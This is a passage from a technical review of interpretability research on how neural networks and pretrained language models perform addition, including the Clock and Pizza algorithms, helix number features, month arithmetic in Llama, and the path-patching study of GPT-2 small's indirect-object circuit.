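2. Average the two points. For 8 and 6 the average is (−0.75, −0.433), a point inside the circle at an angle of 210° and a distance of 0.866 from the centre.
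3. Double the angle. Twice 210° is 420°, or 60°, which is again the position of 2.

This works because the midpoint of two points on a circle lies either at the average of their angles or directly opposite. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the right sum either way, since the extra 180° becomes a full turn. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The points closer to that line than to any other answer's line form two opposite slices, hence the name.

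The distance from the centre comes from two more identities:

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The second factor on each line gives the direction of the midpoint, and the absolute value of the first, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, gives its distance from the center of the circle. This distance depends only on how far apart the two numbers are. The points for 8 and 6 are 60° apart, so their midpoint is cos 30° ≈ 0.866 from the center.

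The network can double the angle without multiplying by using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Subtracting the absolute values of the midpoint's two coordinates gives roughly the cosine of the doubled angle, and the same operation along axes turned by 45° gives the sine. For 8 and 6, the result is (0.317, 0.612), at about 63°, which is still closer to 2 than to any other number. Zhong and colleagues traced the calculation through the weights of one trained network without attention and found a more complicated version that used 44 neurons for one circle.

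The midpoint's distance from the centre carries through to the output as an extra factor:

Pizza logit for c ≈ |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

This factor is the algorithm's weakness. The points for 1 and 7 are 180° apart, so the factor is cos 90°, which is 0, and every candidate scores zero. The pairs 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8, 10 and 0. A later step that uses only the midpoint therefore cannot distinguish these pairs.

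With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly opposite. Using several circles helps here too. Numbers that differ by 10 are almost opposite on the circle with k = 3, where the factor is 0.03, but only seven steps apart on the circle with k = 17, where it is 0.93.

### The evidence at modulus 59

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs. Model A, which had constant attention, was their example of the Pizza algorithm, and Model B, which had ordinary attention, was their example of the Clock algorithm. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two labels.) Both models arranged their embeddings in circles, so it was impossible to tell from the embeddings which algorithm each model used. Zhong and colleagues therefore devised two measurements whose expected results differ between the two algorithms.

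Gradient symmetricity measures whether a small change to the embedding of a affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the embedding of b. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients of a candidate answer's logit with respect to the two embeddings, averaged over 100 random combinations of input pair and candidate answer. In a Pizza, the two embeddings enter only through their sum, so the gradients match. In a Clock, the embeddings multiply each other, so the gradient for each depends on the other.

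Distance irrelevance measures whether the score of the correct answer depends on a − b:

distance irrelevance = (average spread of correct logits among pairs with the same a − b) / (spread over all pairs)

where "spread" is the standard deviation. A value near 0 means that the difference between the numbers almost determines the score, as the Pizza's extra factor implies. Values for Pizzas typically fell between 0 and 0.4, and those for Clocks between 0.4 and 1.

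They also replaced the embeddings with versions that contained only one or a few circles. With a single circle, Model A got 32.8% of all pairs right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. Model B's accuracy did not vary with a − b.

| Measurement | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (ordinary attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
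| Accuracy with only the three main circles | 91.4% | 100% |

Model A also contained three weaker circles, each partnered with a main circle. Numbers nearly opposite each other on a main circle were close together on its partner. Removing the weaker circles from the trained model lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that they form early in training to handle the nearly opposite pairs, which the Pizza algorithm handles poorly, and that weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero, later shrinks them.

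Finally, they isolated each of Model A's main circles and compared all of its logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance, and the Clock formula about 75%. Testing only the Clock formula could have been misleading, because the two formulas overlap so much that a network using either one will mostly fit the other. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) found that the Clock's terms explain 81% of the variance in artificial logits built from the Pizza formula, and that the Pizza's terms explain just as much of the variance in artificial Clock logits.

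### Which networks learn which algorithm

To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, Zhong and colleagues trained many transformers intermediate between Model A and Model B. They mixed learned attention weights with constant ones in a proportion called the attention rate, which runs from 0 (all constant) to 1 (all learned). At a fixed width of 128, networks with a low attention rate learned the Pizza algorithm and those with a high rate learned the Clock algorithm, with a clear transition between them. Across widths from 32 to 512, the transition occurred at higher attention rates in wider networks. They suggest that extra width strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention.

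Attention therefore makes a Clock more likely but does not guarantee one. Several tries at a width of 1,024 with fully ordinary attention produced a network with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995, which makes it a Pizza by both measures. Some networks may also be hybrids that run a Clock on one circle and a Pizza on another.

All these comparisons left out most of the networks, because they covered only those with circular embeddings, which Clock and Pizza are meant to describe. Among one-layer transformers that answered every validation question correctly, 34.31% had circular embeddings. In networks with two, three and four layers, the shares were 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08%. In the rest, the embeddings formed lines, looping three-dimensional curves or other shapes. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these shapes to future work.

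McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer an explanation for the odd shapes. Plotting two principal components (the directions in which the embeddings vary most) against each other gives a circle if they share a frequency. If their frequencies differ, the same kind of wave traces a looping curve. In the modulus-91 network they examined, every non-circular plot came from such a mismatch.

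This explains the curves but probably not all the excluded runs. Zhong and colleagues filtered networks with a score that checks each of the first four components separately, and a pure wave of any frequency passes. A network fails only if some of these components are not pure waves, for instance because they mix several frequencies.

### One template for all the networks?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clocks, Pizzas and ordinary multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of MLP layers) all follow one more abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 (7 × 13) leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

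A prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the exact theorem gives no such shortcut. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. They find that the input to a typical first-layer neuron is close to

cos(w(a − s)) + cos(w(b − r))

where s and r are fixed shifts. All the neurons with one frequency together favour a band of candidate answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Another frequency puts the numbers in a different order and favours a different band. Added together, the bands leave one answer ahead of the rest.

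They treat the frequencies as random and estimate that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of about 90, their formula gives an even chance of a reasonable gap between right and wrong answers with four or five frequencies, which matches what they saw in trained networks. They also replaced neurons with fitted sine waves in networks with one to four layers, under many training settings, and accuracy stayed at 100% in a large share of those settings. The simple form was enough for the first layer, but later transformer layers needed an extra wave in a + b. This replacement test provides causal evidence from far more networks than the detailed study of one Clock and one Pizza.

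The template is loose, however, and some of the evidence for it is weak, because opposite results were both counted as support. McCracken and colleagues found that with modulus 66, networks preferred frequencies that share a factor with 66, and took this as strong evidence that networks tend toward the behavior the theorem describes. With modulus 91, they found no such preference in perceptrons over 100,000 runs, and took this as strong evidence that networks learn the same thing for prime and composite moduli.

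Clock and Pizza can share a template and still be different. McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, a standard method of exploring a graph, which programmers can implement with different data structures. They grant that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the features the template needs. Zhong and colleagues could accept all of this and still distinguish Clock from Pizza.

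### The same disc in both models

A second study from largely the same group does reject the distinction. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined the original Model A and Model B that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped the first-layer neurons by frequency, recorded each neuron's input for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and examined the shape these values form.

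In the Clock, attention has already added the angles, so every pair of numbers should lie on a circle, at the position of its sum. In the Pizza, the network has only added the embeddings, so the pairs should fill a disc. The pairs filled a disc in both models. In each, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance, and pairs of nearly opposite numbers were near the centre.

The formula for a typical neuron explains why. If the neuron applies the same phase shift φ to both numbers, then

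cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

The right-hand side already contains the Pizza's factor. The neurons in the group all read the same two coordinates, those of the midpoint, and differ only in the direction φ along which they read them. If the shifts for a and b are unrelated, the group needs four coordinates and the shape is a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the Clock's circle cannot occur in the first layer.

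They then checked the phase shifts across 703 trained models by recording which pair of numbers, a and b, activates each neuron most strongly. If the shifts are equal, that pair has a = b. Models with constant attention and models with ordinary attention gave very similar distributions, both concentrated near a = b and 0.02 to 0.03 apart on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Both were about 0.17 to 0.21 from the distribution for a perceptron that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. That perceptron did form a torus.

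### Representation or algorithm?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of attention produce the same algorithm. Their evidence for a shared representation in the first layer is strong, but it supports a shared algorithm less well, because Zhong and colleagues had instead measured how the output depends on the inputs.

A network can start from a disc and still produce Clock-like logits if its neurons and output weights compensate for the midpoint's varying distance from the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues infer from the disc that the logits of both models must depend on a − b. But Zhong and colleagues measured a distance irrelevance of 0.85 in the same released Model B, and found that its accuracy with one circle isolated did not vary with a − b. The variance outside the two main dimensions is under 1%, but a small signal can still affect the output. Moisescu-Pareja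 and colleagues also report that a few neurons in transformers with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum a + b. They regard attention in these transformers as a weak source of non-linearity, which would make the Clock's multiplication a minor part of the mechanism.

Their results on the two older metrics are also compatible with a difference between the architectures. They calculated gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of two inputs and an answer, where Zhong and colleagues had sampled 100. Scores for some networks with constant attention overlapped with scores for some with ordinary attention, so neither metric always separates the two architectures. But the distance between the two architectures' distributions was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity, which they label a very strong difference in their table, and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. In the text, however, they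 describe the architectures as very close under all metrics.

| Work | What it compares | Verdict on Clock and Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | the logits and their gradients | two algorithms |
| McCracken and colleagues | how groups of neurons with different frequencies combine | two implementations of one abstract algorithm |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | mainly the shape of the inputs to the first layer of neurons | one algorithm, with the Pizza's disc in both |

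Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much detail the definition of "algorithm" should include. The factual question is whether Model B's attention layer adds the angles or the later neurons do most of the computation from a disc. The disc is strong evidence against the original Clock account, in which attention does the adding, but it does not show that Models A and B calculate their outputs in the same way. Zhong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

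Newer work has not found the Pizza to be common either, although it used a different architecture. Sager and colleagues trained perceptrons on addition modulo 31 with a range of learning rules. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every network that grokked, higher than in the original Clock. Adding the Pizza's terms to the Clock's barely improved the fit. Their networks received the two numbers side by side, and both Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues had already found high distance irrelevance in such networks. How the two numbers enter the network seems to matter at least as much as whether it has attention.

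### What counts as evidence for one explanation

High accuracy is weak evidence that a network uses any particular algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealised networks, built from different combinations of square and cosine waves, and proves that all three approach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer widens. A formula's fit to the logits is better evidence, but it can overstate or understate how well the formula describes the network. The Clock formula explained 75% of the variance in the logits of a network that the Pizza algorithm's discoverers classed as a Pizza. In the standard networks of Sager and colleagues, the Clock's terms explained only 57%, yet the fitted function on its own classified every held-out pair correctly.

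Researchers also keep proposing new descriptions that don't clearly contradict the old ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes two-layer networks as taking a majority vote among frequencies. This may be a different algorithm from the approximate remainder algorithm, or the same idea in other words. To find out, researchers would need to test a prediction on which the two descriptions differ.

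This problem is harder to solve in a large language model, because researchers cannot test every input and usually have one trained copy instead of hundreds. Some have found numbers arranged in circles in pretrained models, but that is only the step that Clock and Pizza share. To distinguish the candidate algorithms, researchers need a case where they behave differently, such as pairs of numbers on opposite sides of a circle, and an intervention that isolates that circle. Even then, more than one algorithm may match every intervention they try, a possibility that later work on causal abstraction made precise.

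## Do pretrained language models add numbers the way the small networks do?

Pretrained language models learn about numbers from ordinary text, where people write in base 10 and sums rarely wrap around. If the Clock algorithm appeared in them anyway, that would be good evidence that a mechanism can carry over from a toy model. In 2025, two researchers reported finding it. Other groups studied the same kind of sums, sometimes in the same models, and described something much less like an algorithm.

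### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three models of 6 to 8 billion parameters. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% correctly.

They ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and examined the residual stream after its first layer. As the number increased, the activations repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Between 0 and 99, the direction in which the activations varied most also rose in roughly a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, like a spiral staircase on which height gives the size of the number and angle gives its place in a cycle. Their formula is

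vector for a ≈ C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. Each cosine and sine pair is a Fourier feature, which encodes the number as a point on a circle with period T. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle with period 2 distinguishes odd from even. Kantamneni and Tegmark included period 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because our number system is base 10.

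To check that the model uses this pattern, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the vector at that number with a substitute for the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. These are the results at the best layer:

| What they inserted | Rise in the logit of the right answer |
|---|---|
| The model's actual vector for the right number | 8.34 |
| The helix formula (nine terms) | 7.21 |
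| The circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| The first nine principal components | 6.13 |
| A polynomial with nine terms | 3.09 |

The helix recovered about 86% of the full effect, and most of that came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect, so the result is not just due to the formula's flexibility. The helix is still not a complete account of how GPT-J represents numbers, because the principal components did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0.

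### The proposed Clock in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark then proposed that GPT-J adds by a version of the Clock algorithm:

1. The residual stream at each number's own token holds a helix for that number.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 read this helix and raise the logit of the answer.

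In the sum 36 + 59, the last digits are 6 and 9. Consecutive digits are 36° apart on the circle with period 10, so 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, which is 180° past a full turn and is the position of 5. The other circles show that the answer is odd, is a multiple of 5 and is at 95 on the circle with period 100.

The evidence is strongest that GPT-J represents the sum as a helix. At some layers, a nine-term helix in a + b reproduced the effect of the last token's vector better than 27 principal components did. The evidence that different components do different parts of the addition is also fairly strong. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads achieved 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of those 20 mainly carried the two inputs. When all but 1% of its neurons were held at their average activations, GPT-J still completed 80% of the prompts correctly.

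Step 3 is the weak point. It would make this a Clock, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication it needs. They suppose that the MLP layers use the same trigonometric identities as the toy network. But in the original Clock account attention does the multiplying, while in GPT-J it mostly moves the inputs. Circular representations of the inputs and the sum are also compatible with the Pizza algorithm or a memorised table. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be only one of several methods the models combine.

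The other two models also had helices for the inputs and the sum, but the layer-by-layer account applies only to GPT-J. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama-3.1-8B. The suspected reason is that Llama uses gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream.

### A bag of heuristics

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had concluded that language models do not use an algorithm for arithmetic at all. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B, but they looked at GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B too, as well as Llama-3-70B.

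Patching prompts such as "226 − 68 =" revealed a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP layers. With everything outside the circuit held at its average, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96, measured by the logit of the right answer relative to the highest logit. In each of the last 16 layers, about 200 neurons (1.5%) were enough to keep faithfulness high.

They then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a particular remainder, a pattern of digits or a range of values for one of the inputs. On "226 − 68 =", each relevant neuron slightly raises the logit of 158, usually along with those of many other numbers, and the model answers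 158 because its logit is raised the most in total. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such heuristic. The matching was fairly loose, since it required only 60% overlap between the prompts that most activated a neuron and those that fit the heuristic.

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by zeroing all the neurons that implemented one heuristic. Accuracy dropped by an average of 29% from 95% on prompts where that heuristic applied, and usually dropped less on other prompts. In Pythia-6.9B, they also removed 25 neurons per layer from across all the heuristics relevant to a given prompt, which brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The heuristics built up gradually over training, without the abrupt change seen in networks that grok modular addition.

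They predicted that the model would make mistakes where too few heuristics applied, but the prompts it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' combined contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the failed prompts, which only partly explains the errors.

### Rough size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a third account of addition, based on a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper uses attribution graphs, diagrams of how learned features influence one another on a single prompt. The addition study first appeared in the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*.

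For 36 + 59, the graph has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other finds the last digit. In this path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" acts like an entry in a memorised addition table and activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph for that conversation showed the same features as before, so the model's explanation did not match the mechanism in the graph.

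The lookup feature is also active in contexts that don't look like ordinary sums, such as when the model has to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding ends in 9, so adding the volume number gives a year ending in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence for the last-digit path, since they intervened on the model itself and its output changed as predicted. It is uncertain how typical this case is, because they published successful examples and got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

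### One mechanism at three levels?

These accounts overlap a good deal. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it reads the circle with period 10. That circle also holds the information that Claude's last-digit path needs. The straight line and the circle with period 100 could supply the sum's rough size. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features contribute to addition and object only to treating them as the whole mechanism.

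The two accounts still disagree about how the model produces the answer. In the Clock account, the middle layers build a single representation of the sum, and the later layers read the answer from it. In the bag of heuristics, many neurons independently raise the answer's logit, and their order does not matter. The patching results for the helix of a + b support a shared representation, at least in GPT-J. But the two accounts are not mutually exclusive, because some of the heuristic neurons write features for later layers instead of raising the logits of answers.

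The other disagreement is about how the models combine two digits into one. A rotation applies the same rule to every pair of digits, while a lookup table stores "6 plus 9" as a separate fact. Lindsey and colleagues found a table, and Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate a rotation. The models may differ, but the tools may matter too, since a method that explains activations with a few active features at a time could split a smooth circle into separate digits.

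### Shared neurons for symbols, word problems and code

If the heuristic neurons are a general mechanism for arithmetic, a model should use the same ones when a sum is written in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in three Llama-3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They ranked neurons separately for bare symbols, word problems and Python code, and kept those that ranked highly in all three.

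In Llama-3-8B, the overlap peaked among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. The next experiment kept only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers and replaced the others with averages. Performance on addition and subtraction came close to the full model's when the shared set came from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer. Removing the shared neurons damaged performance quickly, while removing equally many random ones had little effect. Attention and the earlier layers stayed intact throughout, so these results apply only to the last part of the computation.

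Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none. They infer that the failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits. However, the copied activations came from layer 16 onwards at the last token, where a probe could read the answer by layer 19, so the copying may have transferred a partly computed answer. That would still show that the three forms share a code for answers, but it would be weaker evidence about why the model fails.

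The set of neurons involved was more stable across the three forms than the neurons' roles. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three forms, though for addition 53.9% did. Exact matching is strict because one neuron can belong to several types, and a more lenient measure of overlap averaged 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Six months after August

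Month arithmetic is a more favorable test of the toy result than the ordinary addition in these studies, because months wrap around. Earlier work had also shown that language models represent the months as points on a circle, so the Clock seems well suited to a question such as "what month is six months after August?" August is month 8, and 8 + 6 is 2 on a circle of twelve, which is February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether Llama-3.1-8B finds the answer by moving around that circle.

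They asked the model similar questions about weekdays and about hours on a 24-hour clock. For offsets of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% of those about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. With offsets of up to two cycles, it got every month question right when the answer fell in the same year, but only 55% of those where it had to pass December. This gap was an early sign that the model might not be using a rotation, which would treat the step from December to January like any other.

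To locate the computation, they used DAS to find the directions that carry the starting point, the offset and the answer, training it separately for each task at the last token. Suppose the researchers copy the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If they have found the right directions, the model should answer "December", two months after October. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer. The best results at layer 18 were as follows:

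| Task | Starting point, before the MLP layer | Offset, before the MLP layer | Answer, after the MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

After the MLP in layer 18, IIA for the starting month fell by about 80 points. This MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs into an answer in all four tasks, although the inputs to plain addition were harder to separate. The circle of months was present at the month's own token in every layer. At the last token, where the model combines the inputs, probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already formed the answer.

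### Fourteen, then February

A network that adds modulo 12 does not need to distinguish 14 from 2. The two numbers are the same point on a circle with period 12 but are two steps apart on a circle with period 10. Patching between tasks can therefore show whether the model has computed the ordinary sum or the sum modulo 12.

Feucht and colleagues first copied the answer from plain sums into questions about months. If the model uses ordinary addition for both, inserting the result of "6 + 8 =" (14) should produce "February", two months after December. For all three cyclic tasks, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, it did so about as often as it answered unmodified questions correctly.

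Patching in the opposite direction was more revealing. Copying the result of "six months after August" into an unrelated sum tended to make the model answer 14. Over 60% of these swaps produced the predicted number, counting answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they gave different numbers after patching. The swap never made the name of a month more likely. Even when the model had answered the original question wrongly, 63% of the swaps produced the correct sum, such as 30 for "twenty months after October". In those cases the model could add but could not convert the result into a month.

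A plausible explanation for the extra 100 is that sums of months are always small, so the model may leave the hundreds digit unspecified. The answer to the addition prompt can then come out with or without the extra 100.

### The 28 neurons

Feucht and colleagues next looked for the neurons that write the sum. They found 28 in the layer-18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, whose output lay largely within the directions that DAS had found for plain addition. Nearly all the neurons that met the same threshold for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

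| Task | Accuracy, untouched | With the 28 neurons set to zero | With every other neuron in that MLP layer set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% |

The cyclic tasks here use offsets of up to one cycle. On the hours task, the model without ablation scores lower than the 97% that Feucht and colleagues report elsewhere. These ablations are the best evidence that the tasks share a mechanism, because the same few neurons are important in all four tasks and are nearly sufficient within their layer. Two of these neurons deal with odd and even numbers, and zeroing only those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

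The neurons may also perform the multiplication that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. In about 17 of the 28, the neuron multiplies one reading that responds mainly to the starting point by another that responds mainly to the offset, which is the kind of product the trigonometric identities need. But in plain addition, both readings mixed the two inputs in all 28 neurons, so it is still unclear whether Llama adds angles as the Clock does.

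Steering gave weaker support. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition to find the circles, then used the probes to set the sum in a cyclic question to a chosen value. On average, the model's answer moved to the chosen month, weekday or hour, but only when they made the circles ten times their normal size. A change that large could have effects that the model's normal activity does not. Even then, the method mostly failed on some questions, such as "three months after January". They take this as a sign that the Fourier features in layer 18 do not fully control what later layers do.

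The weekday results are also inconsistent. The researchers had to number Monday as 5 to predict the patching results, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the days. They also do not explain how it turns 14 into February, and they studied only one model.

### What the geometry does and does not reveal

The periodic codes for numbers found in the toy networks also appear in all three language models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons that write to these codes are necessary for most of the model's accuracy. Other models' errors may also show traces of such codes. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day found that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A model that represents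 parity separately would make such errors. But Llama and Gemma models of similar size showed no such pattern, and nobody has yet looked for the cause inside Qwen.

Llama appears to add months using its general method for addition and convert the result afterwards, which also explains why it does badly when a sum passes December. It does not add modulo 12 directly, as a small network trained on that task would. A network trained only on sums modulo 59 needs no other kind of addition, while a language model sees far more ordinary arithmetic than questions about months.

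The least reliable assumption turned out to be that a shape in the activations reveals the computation. The months do form a circle in the activations, but the model does not do the addition on that circle. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) examined this problem more broadly in the same three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. At the last token of addition and multiplication problems, they tested whether a probe can find each quantity, such as a digit or a carry, whether its activations form a definite shape, whether that shape belongs to the quantity or comes from a related one, and whether removing the shape changes the output.

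Whenever the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was either a helix whose radius changes with the number or a product of two circles, which refines the original helix account. But 81% of the shapes came from related quantities by Kumar and colleagues' test, and only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and data treatment passed all four criteria. That count depends on strict thresholds and on which related quantities they chose to remove. Some of the failures were predictable, since the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two inputs. Removing shapes that came from related quantities affected the output about as often as removing shapes that belonged to the quantity itself (42% and 41% of cases). So a researcher who finds a circle for some quantity and shows that the model depends on it may still be wrong about which quantity the model is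 using.

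## How was the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small found and tested?

Wang and colleagues found the circuit by starting from GPT-2 small's output and working backwards, one group of attention heads at a time. Unlike researchers in the arithmetic studies, they had no toy network trained on their task from which to get a candidate algorithm. Their circuit has 26 heads, and other researchers still use it to test new methods.

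### Mary or John

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something. John is the subject, and his name appears twice. A simple algorithm finds the answer:

1. List the names so far: Mary, John, John.
2. Discard any name that appears more than once.
3. Output the name that is left.

Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, each one token long. They measured the logit difference, which is the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. Since e^3.56 is about 35, the right name is typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's probability averages only 49%, because other words can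 also follow. The logit difference therefore measures how the model chooses between the two names, not why it expects a name at all.

In a companion post, *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, the researchers call their own work "streetlight interpretability" because they picked a well-defined, algorithmic task that they expected they could explain.

### Choosing the right average

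Wang and colleagues removed a head by replacing its output with an average (mean ablation), because setting outputs to zero gave noisy results. The choice of sentences to average over mattered a great deal. They used sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". These keep the grammar of the original but have no repeated name and no single correct answer. They averaged within each template so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

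An earlier version of the work averaged over the original two-name sentences. Removing the heads that detect the repeated name then had little effect, so those heads looked unimportant. According to the companion post, this average removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the information that some name was. Averaging over the three-name sentences removes both.

### Path patching

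Ordinary activation patching changes one head's output and lets everything after it respond. An early head can therefore look important because of a long chain of later heads, and the experiment does not identify the chain. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to measure only the direct connection between one head (the sender) and a chosen destination (the receiver). The receiver can be the final residual stream, or the query, key or value input of some later heads. The method takes four runs:

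1. Run the model on a three-name sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the same outputs.
3. Run the original again. Give the sender its output from step 1 and hold every other head at its output from step 2, while the MLP layers recompute as usual. Save what the receiver would now get.
4. Run the original a last time, insert the saved value at the receiver, and let everything after it compute normally. Note how far the logit difference falls.

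The other heads cannot react in step 3, so the sender's change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) later turned the technique into a general formalism for claims about which parts of a model produce a behaviour.

### The heads that write the answer

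The search began with the final residual stream at the last token, "to". Patching the direct route from each head to the output showed that only a few heads in the last layers matter much. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, raise the logit difference. Here 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers, because they seem to attend to a name and copy it. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. The more strongly a head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers multiplied the residual stream at a name by each head's OV matrix, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a token. They then converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with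 less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names as the name movers do, but lower the scores of the names they attend to. Removing both of these negative name movers from the circuit raised its logit difference to 4.07, above the full model's. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads keep the model from being too confident, since confident mistakes produce a high loss in training.

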